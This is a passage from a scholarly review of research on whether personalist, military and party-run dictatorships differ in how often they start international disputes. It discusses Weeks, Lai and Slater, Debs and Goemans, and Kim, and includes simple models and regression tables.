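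Peceny and Butler thought selectorate theory could explain the pattern. In their account, a party regime's leader needs more supporters than a personalist ruler does, so failure abroad puts his position at greater risk. He should therefore choose his conflicts carefully and fight hard in those he enters, which would also make other states wary of attacking him. But Geddes's types do not measure the size of the winning coalition. A party leader may depend on a dozen men in a politburo, while a personalist ruler may need a whole ethnic group or a large patronage network. Selectorate theory also implies that a mass party run by a few officials holds its leader to account less than a junta does.

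### Military rule and diversionary war

By 2004, personalist dictators looked like the main aggressors. In *Institutions of the Offensive*, Lai and Slater (2006) argued that researchers had focused on the wrong feature of dictatorships. They thought it mattered more whether the regime had the means to keep control of society than whether one man or a committee made the decisions.

Lai and Slater argued that military regimes are less secure at home than party regimes, and so more often turn to desperate measures, including conflict abroad. An army can shoot protesters, but it is bad at the everyday tasks that keep a government secure. A ruling party with branches in every town and workplace can hand out jobs, spot discontent early and bring crowds onto the streets in support of the government. It also gives ambitious people a reason to stay loyal, because they can expect to rise through its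 ranks.

This is a version of the theory of diversionary war, which holds that leaders in trouble at home start conflicts to rally people behind them. A foreign enemy can make opposition look unpatriotic and give the government an excuse to arrest its critics. A quick victory may also persuade people that the leader is competent. The standard example is the Argentine junta's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982, during a deep recession.

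Lai and Slater sorted dictatorships by whether a party or the military held the regime together, and separately by whether one man dominated its decisions. This gave four types, called machine, boss, junta and strongman, names later adopted by Weeks. In data from 1950 to 1992, military regimes started more disputes than party regimes did, whether or not one man dominated.

Weeks agrees that juntas are more warlike than machines but attributes this to officers' beliefs. Officers have spent their careers preparing to use force and are more inclined than civilian officials to think it necessary and effective. If Weeks is right, a junta should be fairly aggressive even when it is secure at home, whereas under Lai and Slater's explanation it should be aggressive only when it is insecure. Both explanations predict that military regimes will be more aggressive than party regimes, so the obvious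 way to test them is to compare secure juntas with insecure ones.

Weeks also rejects the claim that personal rule makes no difference. Bosses like Stalin and Mao had the kind of party organization that, by Lai and Slater's argument, should make diversion unnecessary, yet Weeks expects them to start more conflicts than the machines that followed them. Mao's case poses a second problem for Lai and Slater. The political scientist Thomas Christensen has argued that Mao shelled islands held by Taiwan in 1958 partly to mobilize the Chinese public for the Great Leap Forward, his campaign of forced industrialization. If so, a strong party made a foreign crisis more useful to Mao, because he could use the party to turn public alarm into work.

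There are more general reasons to doubt that diversion explains much. The people most likely to overthrow a junta's president are other officers, and a popular war does not necessarily win them over. A ruler who faces unrest can also repress it, buy off its leaders or resign. Diversion requires a suitable enemy close enough to fight, and foreign governments may notice that he is looking for a fight and avoid giving him a pretext. Bae found in *Authoritarian Regimes, Domestic Stability, and International Conflict* that conflict does not generally benefit authoritarian rulers. Some may still try diversion, because rulers can be wrong about what will save them, and one who expects to fall within months may start a conflict even if it is unlikely to help. But the finding makes diversion less plausible as a regular practice of military regimes, since they could learn from one another's failures.

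### When losing office means prison or death

In *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), Alexandre Debs and Hein Goemans started from what happens to leaders after they lose office. Anthony Eden resigned as British prime minister after the Suez crisis and later took a seat in the House of Lords. Leopoldo Galtieri, who led Argentina into the Falklands War, went to prison for his conduct of it. A leader who expects Galtieri's fate has a stronger reason to avoid anything that might remove him from office, which can include a peaceful compromise.

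A simplified version of their argument shows how this works. Suppose another state demands a border province. The leader can hand it over or fight. Let $r_c$ be his risk of losing office if he concedes and $r_w$ his average risk if he fights. Let $V$ be the value he places on staying in office, $P$ the punishment he expects after losing it and $C$ the other costs of war to him. He will fight if

$$(r_c - r_w)(V + P) > C$$

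Suppose a leader has a 40% risk of losing office if he concedes a province. If he fights, he has an even chance of winning, and his risk of losing office is 5% after victory and 60% after defeat, or 32.5% on average. Fighting therefore lowers his risk by 7.5 percentage points. Suppose also that office is worth 10 to him and the other costs of war are 2. A leader who can retire in comfort ($P = 0$) gains only 0.75 from the lower risk, which is less than the other costs, so he gives up the province. A leader who faces prison or death if he loses office ($P = 40$) gains 3.75, which is more than those costs, so he goes to war over the same province against the same enemy.

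How much the dispute affects a leader's hold on office also matters. If voters care mostly about the economy, conceding might carry a 36% risk of losing office and fighting a 34% risk. Even the leader who faces death would then gain only 1 from fighting, and he would settle. Debs and Goemans argue that democratic leaders' time in office depends relatively little on how a war turns out, and that they usually live well after losing power. This makes it easier for them to make concessions, and easiest when both leaders are democratic.

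This contradicts selectorate theory, in which defeat is more dangerous for a democratic leader than for a dictator. Both accounts could be partly right, because democratic leaders lose office more often whatever happens, so a defeat may add less to a risk that was already high. But that added risk must be large for democratic leaders if selectorate theory is right, and small if Debs and Goemans are right.

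A harsh punishment doesn't always make a leader more warlike. If the chance of victory in the example fell from 50% to 30%, fighting would carry a 43.5% risk of losing office, more than conceding would. The leader who faced death would then be the most eager to settle. A leader who fears a violent end chooses whichever course seems more likely to keep him in power, so he fights only when conceding looks more dangerous.

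The assumption about leaders' fates has good support. In the data of Geddes and colleagues, personalist rulers who lost power were almost twice as likely as party leaders to end up in exile, in prison or dead. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) showed that a leader's fate also depends on how he loses office. A leader who leaves by regular procedures or because of ill health can expect to fare better than one who falls in a coup. When the Soviet leadership voted Khrushchev out in 1964, he got a pension and a country house. Machines may therefore be cautious partly because their leaders can survive losing office, not only because a leader's colleagues would punish him for a reckless war.

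The theory predicts, by contrast, that a secure dictator can concede as freely as he can attack, because $r_c$ and $r_w$ are both close to zero if nobody can remove him whatever he does. In August 1990, Saddam Hussein needed quiet on his eastern border after invading Kuwait, so he accepted the frontier with Iran that he had fought for eight years to change. He stayed in power for another 13 years. On this theory, a boss or strongman should be dangerous only if he fears that a concession will bring him down, whereas Weeks thinks he is dangerous because nobody can remove him.

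Debs and Goemans found that their theory correctly predicted which kinds of dictatorship were more often involved in wars. This evidence is useful because most earlier results concern disputes. But it doesn't show who started the wars, since a state that refuses a demand and is then invaded also counts as involved. They also grouped dictators as civilians, military rulers or monarchs, without considering whether anyone could remove them. This puts Mao with his more constrained successors and Amin with the Argentine generals, so the study's results cannot show whether personal rule makes a difference.

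Debs and Goemans treat war as a failure of two governments to agree, so what one leader can accept depends on what the other demands. In ISSF's *Roundtable 8 7*, a set of reviews of Weeks's later book, Goemans objected that Weeks analyzes each state separately and leaves out this interaction. The objection applies to most of the work from this decade. Other states might demand more from a constrained leader if they know he is cautious, and he could end up in as many conflicts as a reckless one.

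Some of the disagreement over which dictators are most warlike comes from cases that fit two categories. Amin's invasion of Tanzania counts as aggression by a personalist dictator in Geddes's classification and by a military regime in Lai and Slater's.

| Study | What it measured | Most warlike |
|---|---|---|
| Peceny and colleagues | Wars and disputes between pairs of states since 1945, without the initiator | Pairs of a democracy and a personalist dictatorship |
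| Reiter and Stam | Who started disputes between democracies and dictatorships | Dictatorships of all three types |
| Peceny and Beer | Who started disputes between party regimes and personalist dictatorships | Personalist dictatorships |
| Peceny and Butler | Who started disputes among all of Geddes's types, including mixed ones | Personalist dictatorships |
| Lai and Slater | Who started disputes, 1950–1992, by party or military rule and by degree of personal rule | Military regimes, personalized or not |
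| Debs and Goemans | Involvement in wars, by type of leader | Leaders whose office depends on the outcome and who face harsh punishment after losing it |

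## The case that unchecked rulers start more conflicts, 2008 to 2012

By 2010, researchers still disagreed about whether personal rule or military rule makes a dictatorship more aggressive. Jessica Weeks argued that both do, for different reasons. She had started with the narrower question of whether foreign governments have any reason to believe a dictator's threats.

### Why a dictator's threat might be credible

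James Fearon argued in 1994 that a leader who threatens another state in public and then backs down suffers politically at home. Political scientists call this damage an audience cost. A leader who could lose office for bluffing will hesitate to bluff, so other governments should take his threats more seriously. Most researchers assumed this gave democracies an advantage, since voters can punish a leader more easily than a dictator's subjects can.

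In 2008, Weeks pointed out that the people around a dictator can often punish him too. For a threat to be credible in the way Fearon described, people at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader, and must think a failed bluff is worse than never making the threat. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader is at risk. Weeks saw no reason why party officials or military officers would mind a failed bluff less than voters do. Regimes should therefore differ mainly in whether insiders can act against the leader and whether foreign governments can see this.

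Officials who want to remove a ruler face a problem that game theorists call a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag if they cooperate, but one who goes after it alone catches nothing and would have done better to hunt rabbits. Similarly, an official who moves against a ruler alone may be shot. If officials could talk freely, they would soon find out whether enough of them wanted a change, so a ruler who controls the secret police can protect himself by making such conversations too dangerous. Stalin had this protection, but Nikita Khrushchev had no police force of his own, so he did not find out in time about the plot that overthrew him in 1964. The plotters had secured the support of the KGB, the Soviet security service, before they moved.

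Officials must also expect to do well after the leader falls. Nearly all top Soviet officials kept their posts when Khrushchev fell. But Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia raised many of his ministers from obscurity, and they had everything to lose if he fell. Weeks divided monarchies in the same way. In some, the royal family holds the main offices and can restrain the king. In others, such as Iran under the Shah, the king fills those offices with his own followers.

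Weeks tested the argument by measuring how often targets in militarized disputes from 1946 to 1999 responded with military action. If a challenger's threats are credible, fewer targets should respond that way. At this stage Weeks still used Geddes's types, and controlled for relative power, distance, alliances and the issue in dispute.

| Regime type of the challenger | Estimated chance of a military response |
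|---|---|
| Stable democracies, party regimes and family-run monarchies | About 27% |
| Military regimes | About 37% |
| New democracies | 44% |
| Personalist dictatorships | 48% |

When Weeks put all dictatorships in one group, democracies met less resistance, as earlier researchers had found. When she separated dictatorships by type, party regimes met as little resistance as democracies, and the estimate for military regimes was too uncertain to distinguish from the estimate for democracies. Among the established kinds of dictatorship, only personalist ones clearly met more resistance than democracies.

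But targets may resist personalist dictators because those dictators' armies fight badly, whether or not the targets believe the threats. Weeks replied that a challenger's share of the two states' military capabilities did not predict resistance, even with personalist regimes left out. This only partly answers the objection, because the usual measures of capabilities cover things like soldiers, spending and steel production. A state can have plenty of all three and still have an army led by officers chosen for loyalty.

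### Do audiences punish broken threats?

Critics, mostly people who studied democracies, soon challenged Fearon's idea. In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) examined crises since 1945 and found hardly any in which people at home punished a leader for not carrying out a threat.

Suez is their clearest case. On 30 October 1956, Britain and France gave Egypt and Israel 12 hours to pull back from the canal and threatened to intervene if they refused. When Egypt refused, Britain and France bombed its airfields and landed a small force, then stopped within a week under American financial pressure. Prime Minister Anthony Eden had made a clear threat and largely failed to carry it out. But after the ceasefire, 53% of British respondents agreed with his handling of the crisis, and his party increased its majority at the next election. In September, only 34% had favoured an ultimatum,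 while 49% had opposed one. Many people seem to have been glad that Eden gave up a policy they had never liked.

Voters did turn against President Jimmy Carter in the Iran hostage crisis, which began when Iranian students seized the American embassy in November 1979. By March 1980, a month before Carter threatened military action, 60% of Americans thought he should have taken stronger action. They would probably have punished his weakness even if he had never made the threat. Snyder and Borghard add that leaders rarely make threats clear enough to commit them to act, and prefer to warn of unspecified "grave consequences".

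Defenders of audience costs can reasonably reply that leaders who fear punishment for bluffing will avoid threats they might not carry out, so historians will find few cases of punishment even if the fear is real. In survey experiments, the political scientist Michael Tomz found that people disapprove of a leader who makes a threat and backs down, whatever they think of the policy. Snyder and Borghard respond that some leaders do back down, and that the consequences can be observed. They also argue that a survey draws far more attention to the broken threat than the news would. But the leaders who backed down may have been the ones who expected to go unpunished. The historical cases therefore make it unlikely that audience costs determine the outcome of many crises, but they can't show that leaders never worry about them.

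In *The Illusion of Democratic Credibility*, Downes and Sechser (2012) challenged the statistical evidence that democracies' threats are more likely to succeed. They found that the data sets behind it contain few successful threats by democracies, and few real threats of any kind. For example, a militarized dispute may begin when a patrol boat seizes a trawler without making any demand. The data sets also don't show reliably whether a threat worked, because a target may refuse a demand without responding militarily, or fire back and concede later. When Downes and Sechser used data on explicit demands backed by threats of force, democracies were no more successful than other states.

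This fits Weeks's view that democracies have no general advantage over dictatorships. But it removes much of the support for her claim that personalist dictators have a special disadvantage, because she measured credibility by whether the target responded with force.

These critics, if right, weaken Weeks's later argument about which regimes start conflicts less than her earlier one. The later argument requires only that insiders would punish a leader for an unwise war, not for saying one thing and doing another, and Snyder and Borghard think that audiences judge leaders on the substance of policy. The criticism also doesn't affect the reasoning about secret police, appointments and plots. Weeks would, however, have to give up the idea that constrained dictators fight less because their threats work.

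Khrushchev's retreat in the Cuban missile crisis shows how hard it is to separate the two kinds of punishment in a dictatorship. *The Times* of London reported soon afterwards that he faced criticism at home for removing the missiles. His critics may have objected to the humiliation of backing down, the loss of the missiles, or the recklessness of sending them. The last complaint matters most to the question of who starts conflicts, because a leader who expects it has a reason not to start one.

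Snyder and Borghard's cases also point to a weakness in the later argument. The threat of punishment can deter a foolish war only if the audience can tell beforehand that the war is foolish. Before India's war with China in 1962, Indian politicians and voters supported a hard line partly because they expected to win. They got that impression from Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru's government, which was badly mistaken about its own army. A politburo usually knows more than the public, but it may get its military information from people the leader appointed.

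### Three questions about a ruler

In *Strongmen and Straw Men*, Weeks turned from threats to the decision to use force. Her argument depends on three questions about each dictatorship.

The first is whether anyone can punish the leader, which is the same accountability mechanism as in the 2008 argument. A leader whom insiders can't safely plot against can start a war without worrying much about what they will do to him if it goes badly.

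The 2008 argument treated party officials and military officers alike, since both can remove a leader. But an audience with that power won't restrain a leader from starting a war if its members favor war. Weeks argues that civilian officials tend to see force as costly and risky. They don't fight at the front, but a war can damage the economy they live off and endanger their positions. Officers are readier to use force and more inclined to distrust diplomacy and to think that waiting is dangerous.

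If there is no audience, the ruler's own character matters much more. Weeks argues that people who reach such power, like Stalin or Saddam Hussein, tend to be ambitious and to believe that violence works, because they usually have to outmanoeuvre or kill their rivals to get there. The same traits could make them aggressive abroad. A machine or junta may occasionally produce such a person too, but his colleagues can pass him over or remove him.

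A simplified version of the argument shows how these mechanisms affect a decision to attack. Let $p$ be the chance of winning, $G$ the value of the gains, $F$ the costs of fighting, $D$ the cost of defeat and $Q$ the value of leaving things as they are, all from the leader's point of view. He attacks if

$$pG - F - (1-p)D > Q$$

The table gives Weeks's reasoning for each kind of regime, with invented numbers in brackets.

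| | Machine | Junta | Boss or strongman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs of fighting, $F$ | High, since his officials suffer from economic damage and unrest (4) | Lower, since officers see fighting as routine (3) | Low, since other people bear them (1) |
| Cost of defeat, $D$ | High, since officials can remove him (8) | High, since officers can remove him (8) | Low, since nobody can easily remove him (2) |
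| Value of gains, $G$ | Moderate (10) | Moderate (10) | High, since the glory and spoils are his (12) |
| Status quo, $Q$ | Tolerable (0) | Threatening (−3) | Frustrating for a man with grand ambitions (−1) |
| Net benefit of attacking if $p$ = 50% | −3 | 1 | 5 |
| Net benefit of attacking if $p$ = 30% | −6.6 | −2.6 | 2.2 |

With an even chance of winning, the machine stays at peace, while the junta, boss and strongman attack. At worse odds, the junta stays at peace too, because its leader fears defeat as much as a machine's does, but the boss and strongman still attack. If this is roughly right, personalist rulers should start more conflicts than others and lose a larger share of them, which matches their poor record in Reiter and Stam's data.

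In the example, all three leaders have the same estimate of their chances. In practice, a personalist ruler may also overestimate his, because his subordinates are afraid to bring him bad news.

Weeks drew four hypotheses from this argument. The first is that machines should be no more likely to start conflicts than democracies. The second is that juntas should be more likely to start them than either, and the third is that bosses and strongmen should be too. Weeks expected little difference between bosses and strongmen, because the traits that help a man gather personal power probably matter more than whether he was once a soldier. The fourth hypothesis compares these personalist rulers with juntas. Weeks was much less sure about it, because it is hard to say in advance whether a ruler with no audience is more dangerous than one whose audience is inclined towards force.

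The first hypothesis is the most surprising because it implies that a dictatorship can be cautious abroad without representing its people. Weeks accepts that elites avoid the worst of the suffering in a war, but she thinks they still have enough to lose to be cautious, and that they can remove a leader more easily than millions of voters can. This differs from a common view, which goes back to Kant, that a small elite can start wars at little risk to itself because ordinary people bear the harm.

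### The results for 1946 to 1999

Weeks sorted dictatorships into the four types using eight yes-or-no questions about personal rule and five about military rule. The questions about personal rule include whether the leader personally controls the security forces and whether high office depends on his favour. Those about military rule include whether the leader is or was a senior officer and whether officers hold civilian posts in the cabinet. Each regime's score on each set is its share of "yes" answers, and Weeks divided the regimes at 0.5 on both scores.

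A ruler with five of the eight signs of personal rule scores 0.625 and counts as personalist, just like one with all eight. A ruler with three scores 0.375 and counts as constrained. Two different answers can therefore change a ruler's classification from strongman to junta leader, and some rulers near the cutoff could easily have been classified differently.

Weeks then estimated how regime type affects the chance that a state starts a militarized dispute with another state in a given year. One model includes the full set of controls and covers 766,272 directed dyad-years. Another includes fixed effects for each pair of states and covers 27,586. Democracies are the comparison group in both. The coefficients and the odds ratios that follow from them are:

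| | Coefficient | Odds compared with democracies | Odds compared with machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full controls** | | | |
| Machine | −0.459 | 0.63 | 1 |
| Junta | 0.515 | 1.67 | 2.65 |
| Boss | 0.649 | 1.91 | 3.03 |
| Strongman | 0.832 | 2.30 | 3.64 |
| **Fixed effects** | | | |
| Machine | −0.164 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Junta | 0.449 | 1.57 | 1.85 |
| Boss | 0.321 | 1.38 | 1.62 |
| Strongman | 0.287 | 1.33 | 1.57 |

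With full controls, the difference between the boss and machine coefficients is 0.649 − (−0.459) = 1.108. Since $e^{1.108}$ is about 3.03, a boss has about three times a machine's odds of starting a dispute with a given state in a given year.

The first model supports Weeks's main hypotheses. Machines had lower odds of starting a dispute than democracies, and the other three types of dictatorship had higher odds. Weeks concluded only that machines are no more belligerent than democracies. That caution is sensible because the difference between the two nearly disappears when the model includes fixed effects.

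To show what such differences mean for a dangerous pair, Weeks predicted how likely Iraq would be to start a dispute with Kuwait under each type of regime, with everything else about the two countries unchanged. The odds ratios can be applied to the same pair from an assumed starting point. If Iraq under a machine had a 5% chance of starting a dispute with Kuwait in a given year, the first model would put the chance at about 8% for a democracy, 12% for a junta, 14% for a boss and 16% for a strongman. Over ten years, the machine would have a 40% chance of starting at least one dispute, while the boss would have a 77% chance. (Most of these disputes would be threats and border incidents, not invasions like the one in 1990.)

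### Why the gap shrinks with fixed effects

The fixed-effects estimates are much smaller. A boss's odds of starting a dispute fall from 203% above a machine's to 62% above. For strongmen the figure drops from 264% to 57%, and for juntas from 165% to 85%. In the Iraqi example, a boss would raise the yearly chance of a dispute from 5% to only 8%.

Part of the original gap probably came from lasting differences between pairs of states. For example, Iraq's ruler Abdul Karim Qasim claimed Kuwait as soon as it became independent in 1961, years before Saddam Hussein took power, and Britain sent troops to protect it. An ordinary control for shared borders treats Iraq and Kuwait like any other neighbours, so the model may attribute to Saddam's regime some of the danger that came from the old claim. With fixed effects, each pair has its own baseline risk of conflict, which includes the danger from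 such a claim.

But the smaller estimates aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Dropping the pairs that never had a dispute leaves less than 4% of the rows, and the contrast between bosses and machines then depends heavily on a few countries that changed type, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao. Misdating such a change by a few years distorts the estimate more than it would in the full data, where steady differences between countries also contribute. Such errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

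A boss can leave his successors with an unfinished war or an angry neighbour. The resulting disputes then count against the new regime, which would also make the before-and-after difference too small.

Fixed effects can also err in the other direction, because they don't account for anything else that changes at the same time as the regime. For example, the Cold War was ending when communist governments gave way to democracies around 1990. And if a foreign threat helps a ruler take personal control, the threat itself may cause the disputes that follow.

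So the first model, with its threefold gap, probably exaggerates the effect of regime type, and the second may well understate it. Bosses and strongmen probably start more disputes than machines in similar circumstances, perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as many. The order of bosses, strongmen and juntas is much less certain, since juntas have the lowest odds of the three in the first model and the highest in the second.

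### Personal rule and military rule overlap

If personal rule and military rule each made a regime more aggressive by a fixed amount, a strongman would have both effects. With full controls, the coefficient is −0.459 for a machine, which is a constrained civilian regime, and 0.649 for a personalist civilian regime, a difference of 1.108. Among constrained regimes, the coefficient is 0.974 higher for military regimes than for civilian ones. Adding both differences to the machine's coefficient would give a strongman 1.623, or about five times a democracy's odds of starting a conflict. The actual coefficient is 0.832, or 2.3 times a democracy's odds.

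The effects of personal rule and military rule therefore overlap a great deal. Among civilian regimes, personal rule triples the odds of a dispute, but among military regimes it raises them by only 37%. With fixed effects, strongmen even have slightly lower odds than juntas. Military rule likewise makes a large difference when someone can restrain the leader, but very little otherwise.

This is roughly what Weeks's argument implies. Officers are inclined to use force anyway, so a military leader who no longer answers to them was not being restrained much before. Their views also matter less once they have no say. A civilian leader who escapes the regime's audience is freed from a stronger restraint. The results therefore fit Lai and Slater's account better than they first appear to, since in both sets of figures personal rule makes little difference to a military regime. The two accounts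 conflict over civilian regimes, where Lai and Slater saw no important difference between a boss and a machine.

The measures of personal rule and military rule overlap, as do their effects. Some of the questions used to measure personal rule concern what the leader has done to the army, such as whether he has killed or jailed officers. Saddam Hussein was a civilian, but he gave himself a military rank and wore a uniform. It is therefore harder to tell a boss from a strongman than to tell a ruler whom colleagues can remove from one whom they can't.

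In both models, the estimates for juntas, bosses and strongmen are fairly close to one another and well above the estimate for machines. Only machines have an audience made up of civilians. Having powerful colleagues around the leader does not seem to be enough to bring a regime down to the machines' level.

### Evidence on the separate mechanisms

The regressions cannot show why bosses are more aggressive than machines. Bosses may feel safe from punishment, or they may be unusually aggressive men. Either explanation would produce the same coefficients, so evidence for each has to come from elsewhere.

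To assess accountability, Weeks looked at what happened to rulers after they lost wars. Only 12.5% of personalist dictators who lost a war were out of office within two years. Saddam Hussein kept power after his defeat in Kuwait, and it took a foreign army to remove Idi Amin. A personalist ruler's subordinates usually can't overthrow him after a defeat, even when it gives them a reason to.

Personalist dictators have lost too few wars for the figure to be precise, and one ruler out of eight or two out of sixteen would produce it. The rulers who fought may also have been the ones who felt safest. Defeat can still be dangerous for a personalist ruler who is unlikely to lose office, since those who fall often face prison or death. Suppose a ruler values staying in office at 10 and avoiding violent punishment at 40. A 12.5% chance of losing both is then an expected loss of 6.25. A machine leader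 who has a 50% chance of losing office after a defeat, but can expect a pension, has an expected loss of only 5.

On those numbers, the personalist ruler has slightly more to fear from defeat. Weeks's argument requires him to fear it less, so it holds only if he believes he will survive or does not weigh a small chance of disaster very carefully. Debs and Goemans would add that the relevant risk is the extra risk from fighting. If a ruler already has a 10% chance of losing power over the next two years, a lost war that raises it to 12.5% hardly matters to him.

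The selection mechanism has less support, at least for bosses. *Checks and Balances* compares estimates of leaders' personal willingness to use force across Weeks's types. Strongmen and junta leaders tend to score high. If the climb to personal power selected for aggressive men, bosses should score higher than machine leaders. Their scores vary a lot but tend to be low, much like those of machine leaders.

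This is suggestive at most. Such estimates draw on facts about a leader's life, including military service, so soldiers score high partly because of how the measure works. A leader like Stalin, who rose through party intrigue and terror, may not score as especially warlike. The chapter's finding that bosses who are more willing to fight start more disputes also fits the idea that nobody restrains a boss, even if bosses aren't unusually aggressive on average. The chapter finds the same pattern in machines. One explanation it offers is that civilian dictatorships may be better at using propaganda to win support for a war, whereas military rulers may be too insecure at home to risk one.

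Rulers who inherit personal power offer another way to separate the mechanisms. Kim Jong Il in North Korea and Bashar al-Assad in Syria did not have to fight their way up as their fathers had, but they took over the same security services and control over appointments. Heirs like them should start fewer conflicts than founders if selection explains most of the aggression, and about as many if the lack of accountability does. There are few such heirs, and Kim and Assad also inherited their fathers' enemies, so a simple count of their disputes would not show which explanation is right.

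## Rival explanations and finer measures, 2010 to 2021

Weeks found that bosses, strongmen and juntas start more disputes than machines, but this doesn't show that their organization is the cause. A hostile neighbour or a revolution might produce both the type of dictatorship and the disputes, or the rulers who concentrate power might be more violent people. Causation could also run the other way, if wars help rulers take personal control.

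### Contested borders

The political scientist Douglas Gibler argues that unsettled borders cause both autocracy and war. According to the summary of his argument in *Are Military Regimes Really Belligerent?* (Kim 2016), a government that fears losing land to a neighbour builds a large army and centralizes power to pay for it. The army also makes it easier to repress people at home. Once neighbours settle their border, they need fewer soldiers, power becomes less centralized, and democracy becomes more likely in both countries. Gibler calls this the territorial peace. If he is right, democracies are at peace with each other in large part because they settled their borders earlier.

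Nam Kyu Kim applied the same reasoning to military regimes. A ruler who expects an invasion can't safely weaken his army to protect himself from coups, as personalist dictators often do. He needs a capable, united army, which could also overthrow him. Juntas should therefore arise where borders are dangerous, and would get into more disputes there even if officers were no more aggressive than anyone else.

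An invented example shows how large this illusion could be. Suppose any government with a contested border has a 10% chance of starting a dispute each year, and any other government has a 2% chance. If 60% of juntas and 20% of machines have a contested border, juntas will start disputes in 6.8% of years and machines in 3.6%. Juntas will look almost twice as aggressive, even though regime type makes no difference.

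Kim first checked whether juntas arise in such places, using two lists of rivalries. The first includes pairs of states that have had at least three militarized disputes over the same issues. The second includes pairs whose leaders saw each other as threatening enemies, according to historians' evidence. By the first list, juntas were about three times as likely to emerge in countries with a territorial rivalry as in countries with no rivalry. By the second, they were about twice as likely. Rivalries over other matters had no clear effect on the likelihood of a junta, and territorial rivalries did not make machines, bosses or strongmen more likely.

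He then estimated how often each kind of regime started disputes from 1946 to 2000. The first three columns of the table give the odds, relative to a democracy's, that a state starts a dispute with a particular other state. The last column, also relative to a democracy, comes from a separate analysis of how many disputes each country started per year.

| | No control for rivalry | Control for territorial rivalry | Same, with a separate baseline for each pair | Disputes per country per year, with both adjustments |
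|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 1.23 | 1.34 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| Junta | 1.80 | 1.70 | 1.28 | 1.12 |
| Strongman | 1.84 | 1.85 | 1.64 | 1.08 |
| Boss | 2.54 | 2.74 | 3.35 | 1.63 |
| Monarchy | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

(In the last column the baseline is for each country.)

Kim concludes that the link between military rule and conflict disappears once he controls for territorial rivalry. This slightly overstates the result in the second column, where the control lowers a junta's odds of starting a dispute from 1.46 to 1.26 times a machine's. The remaining gap is no longer statistically significant. The separate baselines reduce the gap more. When Kim added them without controlling for rivalry, juntas already had slightly lower odds than machines.

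These baselines are random effects, whereas Weeks's model uses fixed effects. Random effects let Kim keep the pairs of states that never had a dispute, so he could use all 849,862 rows. But he had to assume that how dangerous a pair is has nothing to do with the regimes in it, which is hard to reconcile with his own argument that dangerous borders produce juntas. He got similar results with fixed effects, which don't need that assumption.

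A more serious objection to controlling for rivalry at all is that doing so can treat a junta's own aggression as part of its surroundings. If a junta starts three conflicts with its neighbour, the two states become rivals on the first list. Kim accepts that military rulers might start rivalries to strengthen their position at home, and that his models take the rivalries as given.

His best answer is a test that leaves out rivalries and splits disputes by subject. If officers are simply quicker to use force, juntas should start more disputes of every kind. Juntas and strongmen did start more territorial disputes than machines, but not more disputes over other issues. This isn't conclusive, because officers might care more about territory than civilians do. Still, it is some evidence against Weeks's view that military training makes officers see force as effective in general, and against Lai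 and Slater's view that insecure military rulers look for a fight abroad, since a fight over another issue would serve them too.

Territorial threats do not explain why bosses are so aggressive. They don't make boss regimes more common, and the estimated aggressiveness of bosses rises when Kim controls for them. Kim's account of coups suggests why it rises. If rulers can weaken their armies safely only where foreign threats are mild, personal rule should be easier to build in safe places, and a comparison that ignores territorial threats will make personalist rulers look a bit more peaceful than they are. In addition, bosses were unusually aggressive only in disputes that were not about territory.

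### Are machines still as peaceful as democracies?

Kim's third column conflicts with another of Weeks's findings, that machines were no more likely than democracies to start a dispute. With a separate baseline for each pair of countries, machines have about 1.6 times a democracy's odds of starting one, and the difference is statistically significant.

Part of the reason is probably that Kim and Weeks define machines differently. Kim started from the later version of Geddes's data and counted as a machine every party regime without a military element, including those in which the party shared control with a dominant leader. His machines therefore include the regimes of Stalin and Mao, whom Weeks counted as bosses. Weeks also left about 30% of the years under dictatorship in a residual category, whereas Kim assigned nearly all of them to a type.

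If a few unconstrained party leaders raise the average for the regimes Kim classifies as machines, true machines could still be about as peaceful as democracies. The analysis by country and year supports this possibility, since it finds that machines start only 6% more disputes than democracies, well within the margin of error. But the equality isn't established, because it depends heavily on which regimes count as machines.

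Monarchies, which Weeks's four types leave out, were the most peaceful dictatorships in all of Kim's models. He estimates that a boss is about six times as likely as a monarch to start a dispute, and about three times as likely as a democracy. This contradicts Debs and Goemans, who expected monarchs to be war-prone because they often fare badly after losing power. Kim suggests that royal families share power through councils, which would make many kings more like the head of a machine than a boss. Unlike Weeks in 2008, however, Kim didn't separate family-run monarchies from those controlled by one man. Several of the surviving monarchies are also small, rich Gulf states that have relied on American or British protection and have little reason to disturb the status quo.

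### Revolutions

Revolutions are a more promising rival explanation for the aggression of personalist rulers. Countries that have just had one get into more conflicts, and a revolution removes the parties, officers and officials who might have resisted a new leader. It also tends to bring to power people who were willing to take the large risks of joining an armed movement against a government, and who usually want to change more than their own country. Personal rule might therefore accompany conflict only because both follow revolutions.

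Colgan and Weeks (2014), in *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict*, compared revolutions by the kind of government that followed. They found that revolutions often end in personalist dictatorship, and that those that do are significantly more likely to lead to international conflict than those that end in another form of government. This difference suggests that the upheaval and the new leader's character are not all that matters.

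This is good evidence that revolution isn't the whole explanation, because both groups in the comparison have had one. It is less clear that personal rule made the difference, because whether a revolution ended in rule by one man or by a committee wasn't random. The most ambitious revolutionaries may be the most likely both to push their comrades aside and to attack a neighbour. Foreign hostility could also lead to both personal rule and war, since a revolutionary government under attack has an excuse to concentrate power. Iraq, for example, invaded the new revolutionary state in Iran in 1980.

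The comparison also does not cover personalist rulers who never led a revolution. Colgan and Weeks argue that personal rule protects leaders who already want to overturn the existing order. A dictator who is content with his borders and income may do very little abroad, even if nobody can restrain him. On this reading, personal rule makes a state's behaviour depend more on what its ruler wants, and it is dangerous on average because so many of the men who achieve it want more than they have.

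### The leader as a person

Perhaps researchers should study the rulers directly. Horowitz and Stam (2014), in *How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders*, studied the backgrounds of more than 2,500 leaders in office between 1875 and 2004. Leaders who had served in the armed forces but never seen combat were the most likely to start militarized disputes and wars.

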